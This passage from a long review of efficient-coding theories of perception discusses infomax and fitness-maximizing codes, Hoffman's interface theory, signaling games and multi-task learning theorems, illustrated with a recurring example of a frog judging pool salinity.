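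The formula includes no task, so the edges were not selected for their usefulness. The other two candidates are harder to separate. Edges recur in images because objects have outlines, so an edge detector responds to a frequent pattern that also has a real cause. Olshausen and Field also built a claim about the world into their method by assuming that only a few causes are present at once.

Limited energy is another reason for sparse activity. *Principles of perceptual representation* cites an estimate that the average neuron in the human cortex has enough energy for less than one spike per second, although neurons can fire up to 100 times per second. In one experiment, only about 2.5% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to a given natural image.

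A task can still determine which learned features a brain uses at a given moment. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* (Młynarski and Tkačik, 2022) models 512 sparse-coding neurons whose features are determined by the statistics of natural images. Each neuron has an adjustable threshold, which feedback from later stages can raise to silence it. When the model only had to reproduce one region of an image, it raised the thresholds of neurons that encoded the rest. As the penalty on activity increased, the whole picture deteriorated, but the chosen region stayed clearer than its surroundings. Detecting a tree, following a target and judging whether an image was mostly horizontal or vertical each required a different pattern of thresholds.

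### Precision at category boundaries

People often find it easier to distinguish two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli on the same side. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive it from efficient coding by requiring the network to convey the category of a stimulus instead of the stimulus itself.

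Imagine a series of handwritten shapes that changes gradually from a 4 to a 9. Let x be a shape's position in the series, Y its category and R the network's activity. When the network has many neurons and little noise, the information its activity carries about the category is approximately

I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] P(x) dx

The first term is the information that an exact knowledge of x would give about the category. The second is the part lost to noise. F_code is the network's Fisher information about x. F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change along the series:

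F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of category y at position x, and P′ is its slope. The loss is greatest where the category probabilities change quickly and the network is imprecise, so the network should be more precise where F_cat is large.

If the probability that a shape is a 9 follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), F_cat is the probability of a 9 times the probability of a 4. It equals 0.25 at the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, and about 0.01 where a 9 is 99% likely. A network whose precision matched F_cat could therefore detect a change at the boundary about a fifth as large as the smallest change it could detect where a 9 is 99% likely.

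Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that F_code should match F_cat exactly when the limit is on how much information the activity carries about x. P(x) then has no effect, because common stimuli add equally to the benefit of precision and to the information used. Frequency does matter under other limits. If the network had a bounded response, as the blowfly cell does, the best code would depend on both how common a stimulus is and how quickly category membership changes around it.

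They also found that F_cat peaks slightly to one side of the boundary when the members of one category vary more than those of the other. In networks trained on artificial data and on handwritten digits, the two kinds of Fisher information came to match after learning, and both were largest near the boundaries.

The theory takes the categories as given, so it applies to both useful and natural ones. A network that had to label the frog's pools as good or bad would need the most precision at the two salinities where eggs begin to die.

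### Precision where mistakes are costly

The third rule for placing precision depends on what each mistake costs. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, compare infomax codes with *fitness-maximizing codes*, which lose as little reward as their limits allow. They describe both with one formula:

J(s) ∝ k f(s)^q

J(s) is the Fisher information at stimulus s, f(s) is how common the stimulus is, and k is the total amount of coding resources. The exponent q sets how strongly precision follows frequency. Lowering q moves precision from common stimuli to rare ones, but the common ones remain better coded until q reaches zero, where every stimulus receives the same precision.

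The cell with a limited number of response levels shows where the exponents come from. Suppose an animal sees two stimuli, has to choose the larger, and guesses when both produce the same level. If each level near s covers a range of stimuli of width w, both stimuli fall within a given level there with a probability of about (f·w)². There are 1/w levels per unit of s, so the chance of confusion per unit is proportional to f²w. If all mistakes are equally bad, the loss per unit is also proportional to f²w. Minimizing the total loss with a fixed number of levels makes 1/w proportional to f. Fisher information is proportional to the square of 1/w, so q is 2, as in the infomax rule.

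Now suppose the reward is proportional to s. An animal that makes a mistake loses the difference between the two stimuli, which averages w/3 within one level. The loss per unit becomes proportional to f²w², which penalizes wide levels more. The best allocation has 1/w proportional to f^(2/3), so q falls to 4/3. Precision shifts toward rare stimuli because their levels are wide, and mistakes within a wide level can be large. A stimulus gets no extra precision just for being valuable. If all stimuli were equally common, the two rules would give the same code.

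The table compares these rules with the one that minimizes squared error in estimating s, which *Principles of perceptual representation* gives as f^(2/3). The last column shows how much more Fisher information a stimulus gets than one an eighth as common.

| Goal | Fisher information follows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most information, or fewest mistakes in choosing the larger stimulus | f² | 64 |
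| Least reward lost, when reward is proportional to s | f^(4/3) | 16 |
| Smallest squared error in estimating s | f^(2/3) | 4 |
| Most information about the category, under a limit on information | F_cat | Depends on the boundary, not on f |

These exponents apply when the response is bounded and the noise is constant. Other limits would change them, so a measured q is not enough by itself to identify an animal's goal.

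Schaffner and colleagues first applied the rule to Laughlin's blowfly data. They assumed that flies use contrast to choose among flowers and fruits, and that reward rises steadily with contrast. The resulting curve had no adjustable parameters and fitted the six cells better than the infomax curve that had made the data famous. They call this evidence anecdotal. Nobody knows how contrast relates to a fly's fitness, and recordings from a single setting cannot show that the code adapts when rewards change.

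Park and Pillow reached the same curve without mentioning reward. They penalized each reconstruction error by its size raised to a power p, and looked for the penalty that best explained the recordings. The best fit was p = 1/2, the square root of the error, which reduced the typical mismatch from 0.051 for the infomax curve to 0.015. The agreement supports the shape of the curve but not its explanation, because both analyses used the same recordings and the curve follows from either lost reward or a mild penalty on large errors. Park and Pillow tested only infomax and powers from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and they warn that a different scale for contrast would have changed the result. For another blowfly neuron, which responds to horizontal motion, the best power was 5.75 or 8.5, depending on how common they assumed fast motion to be.

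### Judging tilted stripes under two payment schemes

A better test keeps the stimuli the same and changes only the rewards. Schaffner and colleagues showed people two small patches of stripes for 0.6 seconds and asked which was closer to a 45-degree diagonal. Nearly horizontal and nearly vertical stripes appeared most often, as edges with those orientations do in natural scenes. Under the accuracy scheme, people earned 15 Swiss francs for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. Under the reward scheme, they earned the value of the patch they chose, which ranged from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for exactly diagonal ones. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about three-quarters of the time, and average earnings were about equal under the two schemes.

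In the first experiment, 25 people trained under each scheme on different days. Under the reward scheme, their accuracy improved more for diagonal stripes than for horizontal and vertical ones. The fitted q fell by 0.29 ± 0.15 between the first and second halves of training, while k did not change, so people had redistributed their precision rather than become more sensitive overall. If perception only maximized information, the code should have been the same under both schemes, but by the end q was 0.38 lower under the reward scheme than under the accuracy scheme. That difference is a little over half of the drop from 2 to 4/3 that the theory predicts.

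To test whether training had changed how people saw the stripes or only how they made their choices, the researchers had them reproduce the tilt of a single patch before and after training by rotating another patch to match it. After training under the reward scheme, these settings varied less for diagonal stripes and slightly more for horizontal and vertical ones. Training under the accuracy scheme produced no such shift. The matching task gave no extra reward for diagonal stripes, so the change had carried over to a task with different demands.

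The second experiment tested how early in visual processing the change occurs. Cells in the first visual areas each respond to a small part of the visual field, while later areas combine information across locations. Schaffner and colleagues trained each of 61 people under one of the two schemes, showing patches in only two of four screen positions, and then tested them in all four. Precision shifted only under the reward scheme and only in the trained positions, which suggests that the change occurs early. The effect was small, the statistical evidence for it was modest, and the experiment measured behavior, not neural activity. The researchers acknowledge that attention signals from later brain areas could produce the effect without any lasting change in the early ones.

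Under both schemes, people were still better at judging the common orientations than the rare ones, as the theory predicts for any positive q. Rewards made the code follow frequency less closely but did not remove its influence.

The rarest orientations in this design also paid the most, so people may have attended to diagonal stripes because they were valuable, whereas the theory attributes the change to their rarity. Schaffner and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations by making the least valuable stimuli rare too. The theory predicts that rewards would also sharpen perception of those stimuli, which attention to high pay would not explain.

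### An encoder that later layers could not make up for

A brain might do just as well by using an infomax code in its early areas and computing the value of each stimulus in later ones. Schaffner and colleagues tested this idea with artificial networks. Each network received two pictures of stripes, passed them through a noisy encoder that could carry only limited information, and chose the more diagonal one. Training penalized both lost reward and the information carried by the encoder, but did not require the network to reconstruct its input.

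The encoders nevertheless kept an orderly representation of angle, with similar angles close together. This partly answers D'Amato and colleagues' open question of whether a bottleneck can keep a latent factor when reconstruction isn't required. It did here, though the task itself required comparing angles. Under both schemes, the networks were most precise for common orientations, as people are. Those trained for reward were less precise than the others near horizontal and vertical, and more precise near the diagonal.

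The researchers then took a network trained for accuracy, froze its encoder, and retrained only the later layers for reward. It still lost more reward than a network trained for reward from the start, however large they made the later layers. The difference disappeared once they unfroze the encoder and trained again. All the networks in this comparison were equally accurate, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Later layers can reinterpret the information they receive, but they can't recover distinctions that a noisy encoder has already lost.

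This result is a reason to expect evolution or learning to adjust early perception to rewards, but only where capacity is scarce, because an encoder with almost no noise would preserve enough information for either scheme. The adjustment is also much milder than the frog's change from encoding salinity to encoding payoff. The two kinds of network distributed their precision differently along the same scale of angles, and neither needed to put dissimilar angles into one category.

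Schaffner and colleagues also considered rewards that peak at an intermediate value, such as the saltiness of food. They assumed that the learner first estimates the stimulus and then judges how far it is from the best value. In their simulation, the best code was generally more precise for common stimuli but became less precise around the peak, where the reward is nearly flat and confusing two nearby values loses little of it. A frog that followed this strategy would be least precise about salinity in the best pools, but it could still tell rainwater from brine. The simulation assumed that the code preserves the order of the stimuli, so it doesn't show whether this strategy would also be best for a frog that could send only one bit.

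### Frequency as a result of unfinished training

In the cases so far, precision has followed frequency because noise or a bounded response limited how much precision was available. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, show that precision can also follow frequency in networks without such limits. They measured how much the activity in image-recognition networks changed when they slightly rotated a striped pattern. The networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, as people are. The networks had no noise during the test, and their inner layers had more units than the images had pixels.

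Untrained networks did not show this pattern. When Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity shifted toward the diagonals, but some preference for horizontal and vertical remained because of how the networks process a rectangular grid of pixels. Color avoids that complication. A network trained on ordinary photographs was most sensitive to the most common hues, and when they shifted every hue by 90 degrees on the color wheel, the sensitivity peaks moved too.

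They traced the effect to gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. In a simple network that learns to copy its input, each independent pattern of variation in the images has its own weight, w. A perfect copy needs every weight to equal 1. If a pattern's variance is v and its weight starts at zero, the weight grows over training time t as

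w(t) = 1 − e^(−vt)

At t = 3, a pattern with variance 1 has reached 95% of its final weight, while one with variance 0.1 has reached only 26%. By t = 60, both have passed 99%. The network therefore becomes sensitive to the most variable patterns first and would represent all of them equally well only after unlimited training, so training time is the capacity limit here. A pattern's variance depends both on how often it occurs and on how strong it is when it does.

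Common features might also have been more useful, since a network that learns to classify images has more chances to gain from them. Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness by training a small network to name the orientation of stripes. They made some orientations more common but their labels less reliable, so that each orientation supplied the same total information about the labels. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. But it did not learn a frequent feature that gave no information about the labels, so a feature had to be useful for the network to learn it.

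A bias toward common features should fade with more training if it comes from unfinished learning, but remain if it comes from a fixed limit. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) point out in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* that the frequency-matched code fades when a network without a bottleneck is trained to full convergence. Their network compressed each picture of stripes into five numbers and learned partly by competing with a second network. At the end of training, it was most precise at the common orientations.

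In people, both causes may contribute. Children can see finer stripes as they get older, in some studies into adolescence, and the copying network improved similarly during training. Benjamin and colleagues expect unfinished learning to matter less as people gain experience, but say it may never disappear, because learning can slow once perception is good enough for the task.

### Compression without labels or tasks

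Infomax and sparse coding were mostly theories of the first stages of vision. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) asked whether compression alone could produce more complex features. They built an 11-layer network in which each layer applies a fixed set of edge-like filters to the previous layer's output, then learns to keep only the combinations of filter outputs that vary most across natural images. The layers learn without labels, a task or error signals from later layers.

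Early layers responded to edges and colors, and later ones to textures, shapes and some objects. To test whether people could recognize these features, the researchers showed them a group of images that strongly activated one unit in the last layer, or a group at the opposite extreme, and asked which of two other groups matched it. People chose correctly 87% of the time when the network had learned from 10,000 images, 68% when it was untrained, and 96% when it had been trained with labels on about a million images. Accuracy was 60% when the compression was applied only to the last layer, so the result depended on compressing at every stage. People also responded faster to the features that varied most.

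The network therefore found recognizable features without any reward, which counts against the view that only a task can produce them. This does not show that the features are natural properties. People judged the matches, and their own vision may be tuned to the same common patterns. The experimenters also supplied the edge filters, which explains some of the untrained network's success. The images came from ImageNet, whose photographs people collected by category, so its most variable patterns partly reflect human interests.

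Passi and colleagues also used the network's activity to predict brain scans of eight people looking at natural images. With only 1,000 training images, the network trained by compression predicted responses in the higher visual areas much better than an untrained network did. Adding training with labels after the compression stage improved the later layers' predictions, and this combination outperformed training with labels alone. With 10,000 images, the combination and training with labels alone performed about equally well.

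## Categories that evolve under one payoff and under many

Passi and colleagues' network learned its features without any reward, but an evolved perceptual code spreads only if the animals that have it leave more offspring. Researchers study this by letting simulated animals with different codes compete. In each simulation, a *payoff function* sets what each state of the world is worth to an animal in one task. A *veridical code* groups states by their order or similarity, like the frog's split into low and high salinities. An *interface code* groups states by payoff, even when the states are unlike, as in the frog's split into good and bad pools. Interface codes won most of the early simulations, which gave each animal a single task. Veridical codes can do much better when animals have several tasks.

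### The interface theory of perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, compares perception to a computer desktop. The icons help people use their files, but an icon's color, shape and position don't resemble anything inside the machine. According to Hoffman's *interface theory of perception*, what we see guides our actions in the same way, without resembling the world. The argument runs as follows:

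1. Perception evolves only through its effects on fitness. If two states have the same consequences for an animal, selection can't favor telling them apart.
2. Payoff often doesn't rise or fall steadily with a physical quantity. A thirsty mouse may gain more from a little dew than from a large lake.
3. Information costs time and energy, so an animal can't perceive everything.
4. Where payoff and physical order differ, animals with interface codes therefore leave more offspring, and veridical codes die out.
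5. Human perception evolved in the same way, so it is probably an interface too. Even space and time may belong to the interface and have little basis in the world outside.

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested whether veridical codes die out. In their first simulations, pairs of foragers chose among three territories containing different amounts of food. One kind of forager saw the exact amounts. The other saw only green (above some threshold) or red (below it), but it chose first, because seeing less takes less time. Each forager also lost some payoff for every bit of information it used. The two-color forager drove the other to extinction at most thresholds unless the loss per bit was very small. This shows that a coarse code can beat a detailed one, but the coarse code was still veridical, since every green territory had more food than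 every red one.

A later simulation included an interface code. Each territory had between 1 and 100 units of a resource, and the payoff followed a bell curve that peaked at 50 units. An all-seeing forager perceived the exact amount and knew the payoff for each amount. An ordered forager had three percepts for three consecutive ranges. An interface forager also had three percepts, but one covered the middle of the scale and each of the other two covered a pair of bands, one on either side of the middle. The table shows each kind's average payoff when competing against an ordered forager. In the last column, payoffs are reduced for the information each forager uses, at a rate that takes 10% of the all-seeing forager's expected payoff.

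| Forager | Free information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|
| All-seeing | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| Interface, three percepts | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Ordered, three percepts | 60.2 | 59.8 |

The interface forager drove out the ordered one whenever both were present. Both had the same number of percepts, so this is a fair comparison of two ways to use a limited capacity. The all-seeing forager lost only when gathering information used up more than about 4.3% of its expected payoff. This threshold was lower in more complex environments, about 2.8% with 30 territories and 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. Mark and colleagues conclude that selection can drive true perceptions to extinction, but note that their simulations do not show that it always does.

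Payoff can also shape a code that stays veridical. In games where more of a resource was always better, Mark and colleagues found that foragers did best with category boundaries crowded toward the high end of the scale. A forager looking for the best territory gains little from distinguishing two poor ones. Evenly spaced boundaries would have given more information about the amounts, because all amounts were equally common.

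*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, 2020) uses a theorem instead of simulation. It proves that a perceiver that only maximizes expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. Suppose a signal leaves the frog with a 40% chance that a pool has salinity 4, a 30% chance of 7 and a 30% chance of 8. The likeliest salinity is 4, at which all four eggs survive, but the average over the three possibilities is only 1.9 eggs. A frog that acted on its best guess would choose this pool over one it knew to have salinity 3, where three eggs survive. A frog that kept track of all three chances would avoid this mistake while still representing salinity, so the example counts much less against representing the world than against committing to a single guess.

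Critics have also questioned what should count as a false perception. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* commentary argues that our inability to detect X-rays shows that perception is limited, not that it is wrong. Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, apparently because the glass resembles the females' shiny brown wing cases. Hoffman infers that the beetles rely on a rule of thumb rather than on true information. Martínez cites Cohen's reply that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface instead of wrongly perceiving a female. The simulations avoid this ambiguity by defining veridical codes as those that preserve the order of the states.

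### Games in which near misses pay

O'Connor studies the same problem with signaling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who can't see the state, chooses an action in response. Both earn a payoff only if the action suits the state. O'Connor treats the sender and receiver as parts of one animal, with the signal standing for whatever happens between sensory input and behavior, including what the animal experiences.

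In Lewis's game, a near miss is worth no more than a complete failure, so players have no reason to put similar states in one category. Gerhard Jäger changed this in 2007 with the *similarity-maximizing*, or *sim-max*, game. Its states are points in a space, and each action is ideal for one point. An action's payoff is highest when the state is at that point and falls as the state gets farther from it.

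Suppose an animal in such a game has eight states in a row, numbered 1 to 8, and two signals. It responds to one signal with an action ideal for 2.5 and to the other with an action ideal for 6.5. The sender does best by giving each state the signal whose action is nearest, so the boundary falls halfway between the two actions, at 4.5. The same rule works with more signals or dimensions. It divides the space into a *Voronoi tessellation*, a set of cells that each contain the points closest to one action. The receiver then does best by spacing its actions so that the cells cover regions of equal importance. If all states are equally common and the payoff rule is the same everywhere, the cells are nearly equal in size.

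Voronoi cells are always convex, so they pass O'Connor's test of whether a category respects similarity. Jäger showed that evolution should also produce them. He used the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In this model, the populations that return to their previous state after any small disturbance are those whose senders use Voronoi cells. Elliott Wagner later found that other categories can sometimes persist too, though this is less likely when there are many states.

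The codes that evolve in these games also use their capacity well. In *The evolution of efficient compression in signaling games*, Imel (2023) simulated games with ten states and ten signals, varying how quickly the payoff fell with distance between states. Most of the codes came close to the rate-distortion curve, under both the replicator dynamics and a simple form of learning from reward. Their position on the curve depended largely on how much the game rewarded fine distinctions. The payoff and the distortion measure both depended on the squared distance between states, so the result concerns how well agents compress states when the order of those states already affects payoff.

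O'Connor warns against taking convex categories, which group similar things together, as support for the view that perception tracks natural properties. The distances between states in a sim-max game come from the payoffs alone. If the same actions earn the same payoffs in two states, the model puts both states at the same point, however different they are physically. Rainwater and brine are such a pair for a frog that uses pools only to lay eggs, because both are bad for the eggs. The frog's category of bad pools therefore has no gap in the game, even though it has one on the salinity scale. The model predicts that categories follow similarity of payoff, but it leaves open how closely payoff follows the physical world.

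Hoffman's conclusion also requires the assumption that physical structure and payoff structure are largely unrelated, and O'Connor finds no good reason to accept that assumption. Similar situations usually reward similar actions, as in her example of leopards 20 and 21 feet away, but dissimilar situations can reward the same action too. O'Connor therefore takes a middle position, in which perceptual categories reflect similarity better than difference.

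In *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor adds that categories can respect the structure of the world and still be partly conventional. For example, if all wind directions are equally common and payoff depends only on the angle between the true direction and the one acted on, a two-signal code that separates north from south does as well as one that separates east from west, or one that divides the compass along any other line through the center. Each code groups neighboring directions, but nothing in the world favors one code over another. O'Connor notes that defenders of natural kinds can respond with *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are many real ways to divide up the world and that we select among them according to our interests.

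### When payoff depends on a second cue

Martínez accepts, for the sake of argument, Hoffman's claim that payoffs usually rise and then fall. He objects to how the simulated animals decide. They receive one signal about one cue and rank the signals in a fixed order of preference. He first reproduces Hoffman's result in a model where an animal uses four signals to choose among resources that vary on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single bell-shaped payoff that peaks in the middle, the best interface code yielded 0.67 and the best veridical code 0.48.

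He then changes the model to resemble the choice facing some bark beetles, which judge a tree by both its odor and the color of its bark. In the model, the best odor level is 0.2 on dark-barked trees and 0.8 on light-barked ones. The beetle senses odor and bark color separately, so its code for odor has to serve both kinds of tree. With a veridical code, the beetle can prefer the lowest odor category on dark bark and the highest on light bark. This scores 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface code he considers. The veridical code does better whenever the two best odor levels differ by more than about 0.15, the standard deviation of each payoff curve.

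Odor and bark color are each of little use to the beetle alone. The part that detects odor can't calculate how good a tree is, so the beetle does better if that part signals the odor and a later stage, which also receives the bark color, makes the decision. Martínez suggests that this need to combine complementary information may push perception toward objective categories.

The difference between 0.66 and 0.44 probably overstates the benefit. In the model, an animal with the veridical code reverses its preferences when the bark color changes, but an animal with an interface code keeps the same preferences on both kinds of tree. A beetle with the interface code tuned to light bark could do much better on dark bark if it preferred the odors it avoids on light bark. A fairer test would let every animal adjust its choices to the task.

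### From one task to two thousand

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They accept that selection rewards only fitness, but argue that perception usually serves many goals. A person may want to burn a stick, lean on it or use it as a weapon, and the stick has a different value for each goal. Averaging these values wouldn't help, because the person needs to know the stick's value for their current goal.

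Their agents chose among 11 resources, numbered in order, and saw each one as either red or green. An agent's code was its list of 11 colors. A code counted as veridical if all the red resources came before all the green ones, or the reverse. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible codes are veridical. The payoff functions were smooth curves, and the researchers excluded any that only rose or only fell, because a code that follows such a payoff is automatically veridical.

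Each generation had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 100 choices. The agent always knew which payoff function applied, worked out which color was worth more on average, and took a resource of that color. Its code stayed the same across payoff functions. Agents left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each color in an offspring's code had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. The researchers tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each.

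With one payoff function, the most common code at the end was veridical in only 8% of simulations. In most of these, the best resources lay toward one end, so a code that followed payoff also happened to preserve the order. The share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

A code tuned to one task is often little help in another. Suppose resource 3 has the highest payoff in one task and resource 9 has the highest in another. An agent that sees resources 2 to 4 as green and all others as red does well at the first task. In the second, its best option is to choose red, which includes resources 1 and 5 as well as 9. An agent that sees the lower half as red and the upper half as green does fairly well at both, by choosing red in the first task and green in the second.

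The number of tasks matters less if the tasks are very different. In a second set of simulations, agents had only two tasks, and the researchers varied how much the two payoff functions overlapped. About 10% of simulations ended with a veridical code when the functions were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth. These payoff functions were generally less sharply peaked than those in the first set, so the percentages from the two sets are not directly comparable.

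The agents always had one bit per resource, so adding tasks changed how they used their capacity without increasing it. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation split the resources near the middle, into five of one color and six of the other. This code preserves order but shows only which half of the scale a resource is in. Berke and colleagues conclude that many goals and inflexible perception together lead people to "perceive the world as it is", a much stronger claim than a two-color code can support.

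Frequency does not explain the order in these codes. All 11 resources were equally common, so an infomax code only has to divide them as evenly as possible, and 924 of the 2,048 codes do that. Only four of the 924 are veridical, yet 82% of the agents had one of those four. The tasks must have favored them over the other 920.

The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If an agent could switch codes with each task, it could use a different interface every time. Berke and colleagues argue that our knowledge and goals do not directly alter what we see, citing visual illusions that persist even when we know they are illusions. They acknowledge that this view is controversial and present their argument as conditional on it. In Schaffner and colleagues' experiments with striped patches, rewards changed people's perception, but over training rather than from one moment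 to the next.

### A second task for the frog

Berke and colleagues suggest a second task for the frog, finding fly larvae in the fresher pools. Suppose it catches 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 larvae in the eight pools, from freshest to saltiest. As before, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 eggs survive in those pools. The table gives the mean squared error of the frog's estimate for each task and the sum of the two.

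| Code | Bits | Egg error | Larva error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad for eggs | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Low or high salinity | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Four levels of egg survival | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Four salinity ranges (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With one bit, the interface code and the veridical code tie for best. With two bits, the frog can use one bit for each task. Pools 1 and 2 are good only for larvae, pools 3 and 4 for both eggs and larvae, pools 5 and 6 only for eggs, and pools 7 and 8 for neither. These groups are the four salinity ranges in order, and no two-bit code has a lower total error. The frog can now tell rainwater from brine, although neither task required it to estimate salinity.

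Each bit still represents a task-useful category, and the bit for eggs has the same value for rainwater and brine. Only the two bits together preserve the order of the pools. Berke and colleagues expect something similar in animals that perceive the world along several dimensions. If an animal has more dimensions than tasks, each dimension can specialize in one task and become an interface. Berke and colleagues expect their original result to hold when tasks far outnumber dimensions.

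The frog's two tasks favored an ordered code because both payoffs change gradually with salinity. The number of larvae even declines steadily, a kind of payoff that Berke and colleagues excluded. Suppose instead that the same catches occur in a different order, with 4, 0, 3, 1, 3, 1, 4 and 0 larvae in pools 1 to 8. The best two-bit code now groups pool 3 with 5, 4 with 6, 1 with 7, and 2 with 8. Its total payoff error is still 0.25, but its error in estimating salinity is 5, barely below the 5.25 of a frog with no signal. Grouping the pools by the four salinity ranges would give a total payoff error of 2.75. If something else, such as shade, determined where the larvae lived, the frog's code would carry information about shade instead.

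The frog has two tasks and two bits on both coasts, and the tasks are equally difficult, so none of these explains why only the first code preserves the order of salinity. It does so because neighboring pools had similar payoffs on the first coast but not on the second. The best code on each coast groups pools with similar payoffs, which is O'Connor's point about similarity in another form.

Berke and colleagues state that their result depends on the same condition. Their payoff functions were smooth, so neighboring resources had similar values in every task. They did not simulate random payoffs, but expect that every possible code would then be equally likely to evolve. That may be roughly right across many simulations, each with its own random payoffs. But within one simulation with only a few tasks, selection should still favor a code that groups resources with similar payoffs, wherever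 they lie on the scale.

They defend the assumption of smooth payoffs by asking why an animal would perceive a dimension unconnected to its fitness. This is a good reason to expect smooth payoffs along the dimensions that animals perceive. But it also implies that usefulness determined which dimensions they perceive, even if the categories along each one are veridical.

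## What competence at many tasks forces a learner to represent

With enough tasks, Berke and colleagues' simulated agents usually evolved codes that preserved the order of the resources. Proving that every competent learner must have such a code requires a theorem. Several theorems published since 2024 show that a learner that performs well enough on a suitable set of tasks must carry certain information about its world, whatever its design or training. In earlier experiments, neural networks trained on many tasks at once recovered the latent factors behind their inputs.

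### Networks trained on many classifications

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on three sets of images with known latent factors. Each of ten tasks was to calculate a different random but smooth function of the factors from an image. By standard measures, networks trained on all ten tasks separated the factors better than networks trained on only one. It remained unclear whether separating the factors improved performance, because the results varied between image sets.

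Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, varied the number of tasks a network learned. Each stimulus had five latent factors. One network scrambled these factors into the activity of a large group of units, only about 4% of which responded to any given stimulus. A second network received this activity and learned the tasks, which were yes-or-no questions about the stimulus. Each question compared a random weighted sum of the five factors with a threshold, so a flat boundary separated the "yes" stimuli from the "no" stimuli.

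Johnston and Fusi then tested whether the trained network represented the factors in a reusable form, which they call *abstract*. With an abstract representation, a rule for telling red berries from blue ones that was learned only on round berries should also work on long ones. They used a *linear decoder*, which estimates a factor from a weighted sum of the network's activity. They fitted it on stimuli from one half of the space and tested it on the other half.

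A network trained on one question kept little besides the answer. When a network was trained on eight questions, decoders that classified stimuli were more than 90% accurate in the half of the space they had not been fitted on. When it was trained on nine, decoders accounted for more than 80% of the variation in a factor's exact value, although the training labels were only yes or no. Making the network wider or deeper had little effect.

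This happens because the answers to P such questions about D factors vary in only about P or D independent ways, whichever is smaller. Training strengthens the part of the network's activity that varies in those ways. With five factors and more than five questions, the network can answer every question from one representation of the factors.

This works only if the tasks have something in common. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into chambers and randomly labeled each one yes or no. Networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the factors, because the answer for one chamber did not help predict the answer for the next. The frog that hunted for larvae in shuffled pools had the same problem. But networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries still recovered the factors when they also had to learn more than 45 random tasks.

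### How calibrated answers fix a position

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a theorem about this kind of learning in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*. Their learner receives noisy readings of a hidden point in a D-dimensional latent space. The readings may be scrambled, as long as different readings stay different. Each task is to judge whether the point lies on a given side of a flat boundary. For a point x, the answer is yes if c·x > b, where c is a unit vector and b is a threshold. The learner has to report the correct probability of yes for every task, not just the more likely answer.

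The proof has four steps:

1. After t readings with noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the point is the average reading, μ. The remaining uncertainty is a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ/√t in every direction.
2. The probability of yes, Y, depends only on k, the distance from μ to the boundary (negative on the "no" side). It equals Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve.
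3. Because Φ always rises, each probability corresponds to exactly one distance: k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Y).
4. Each distance gives one equation, c·μ = k + b. If D of the boundaries have independent directions, the equations have only one solution for μ.

The learner computes its answers from its internal state, so the state must contain any information that can be worked out from those answers. Similarly, a phone's position can be worked out from its distances to several cell towers.

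Suppose the frog's pools differ in salinity and depth, and the frog takes one reading of each with a standard deviation of 1. In one task it judges whether salinity is above 3, and in the other whether 0.6 × salinity + 0.8 × depth is above 5. The frog reports probabilities of 84% for the salinity task and 16% for the combined task. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16, its estimate lies one unit above the salinity boundary and one unit below the combined boundary. Its salinity estimate must therefore be 3 + 1 = 4. For the combined task, 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × depth = 5 − 1, so its depth estimate is 2. The frog's internal state must contain enough information to recover both numbers, although neither task was about depth alone.

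The theorem requires at least as many tasks as factors, boundaries whose directions span the latent space, and some noise. Without noise, every correct probability is 0 or 1, which shows which side of each boundary an input is on but not how far it is from the boundary. Johnston and Fusi's networks recovered the factors without noise, so noise is necessary for the proof but not for every network.

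Neural networks usually compute probabilities with an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ, which lets a linear decoder recover μ approximately. If the boundaries are random and far outnumber the factors, the network also encodes different factors along nearly perpendicular directions, so a decoder for one factor picks up little of the others. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation *disentangled*.

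### A factor that no task touches

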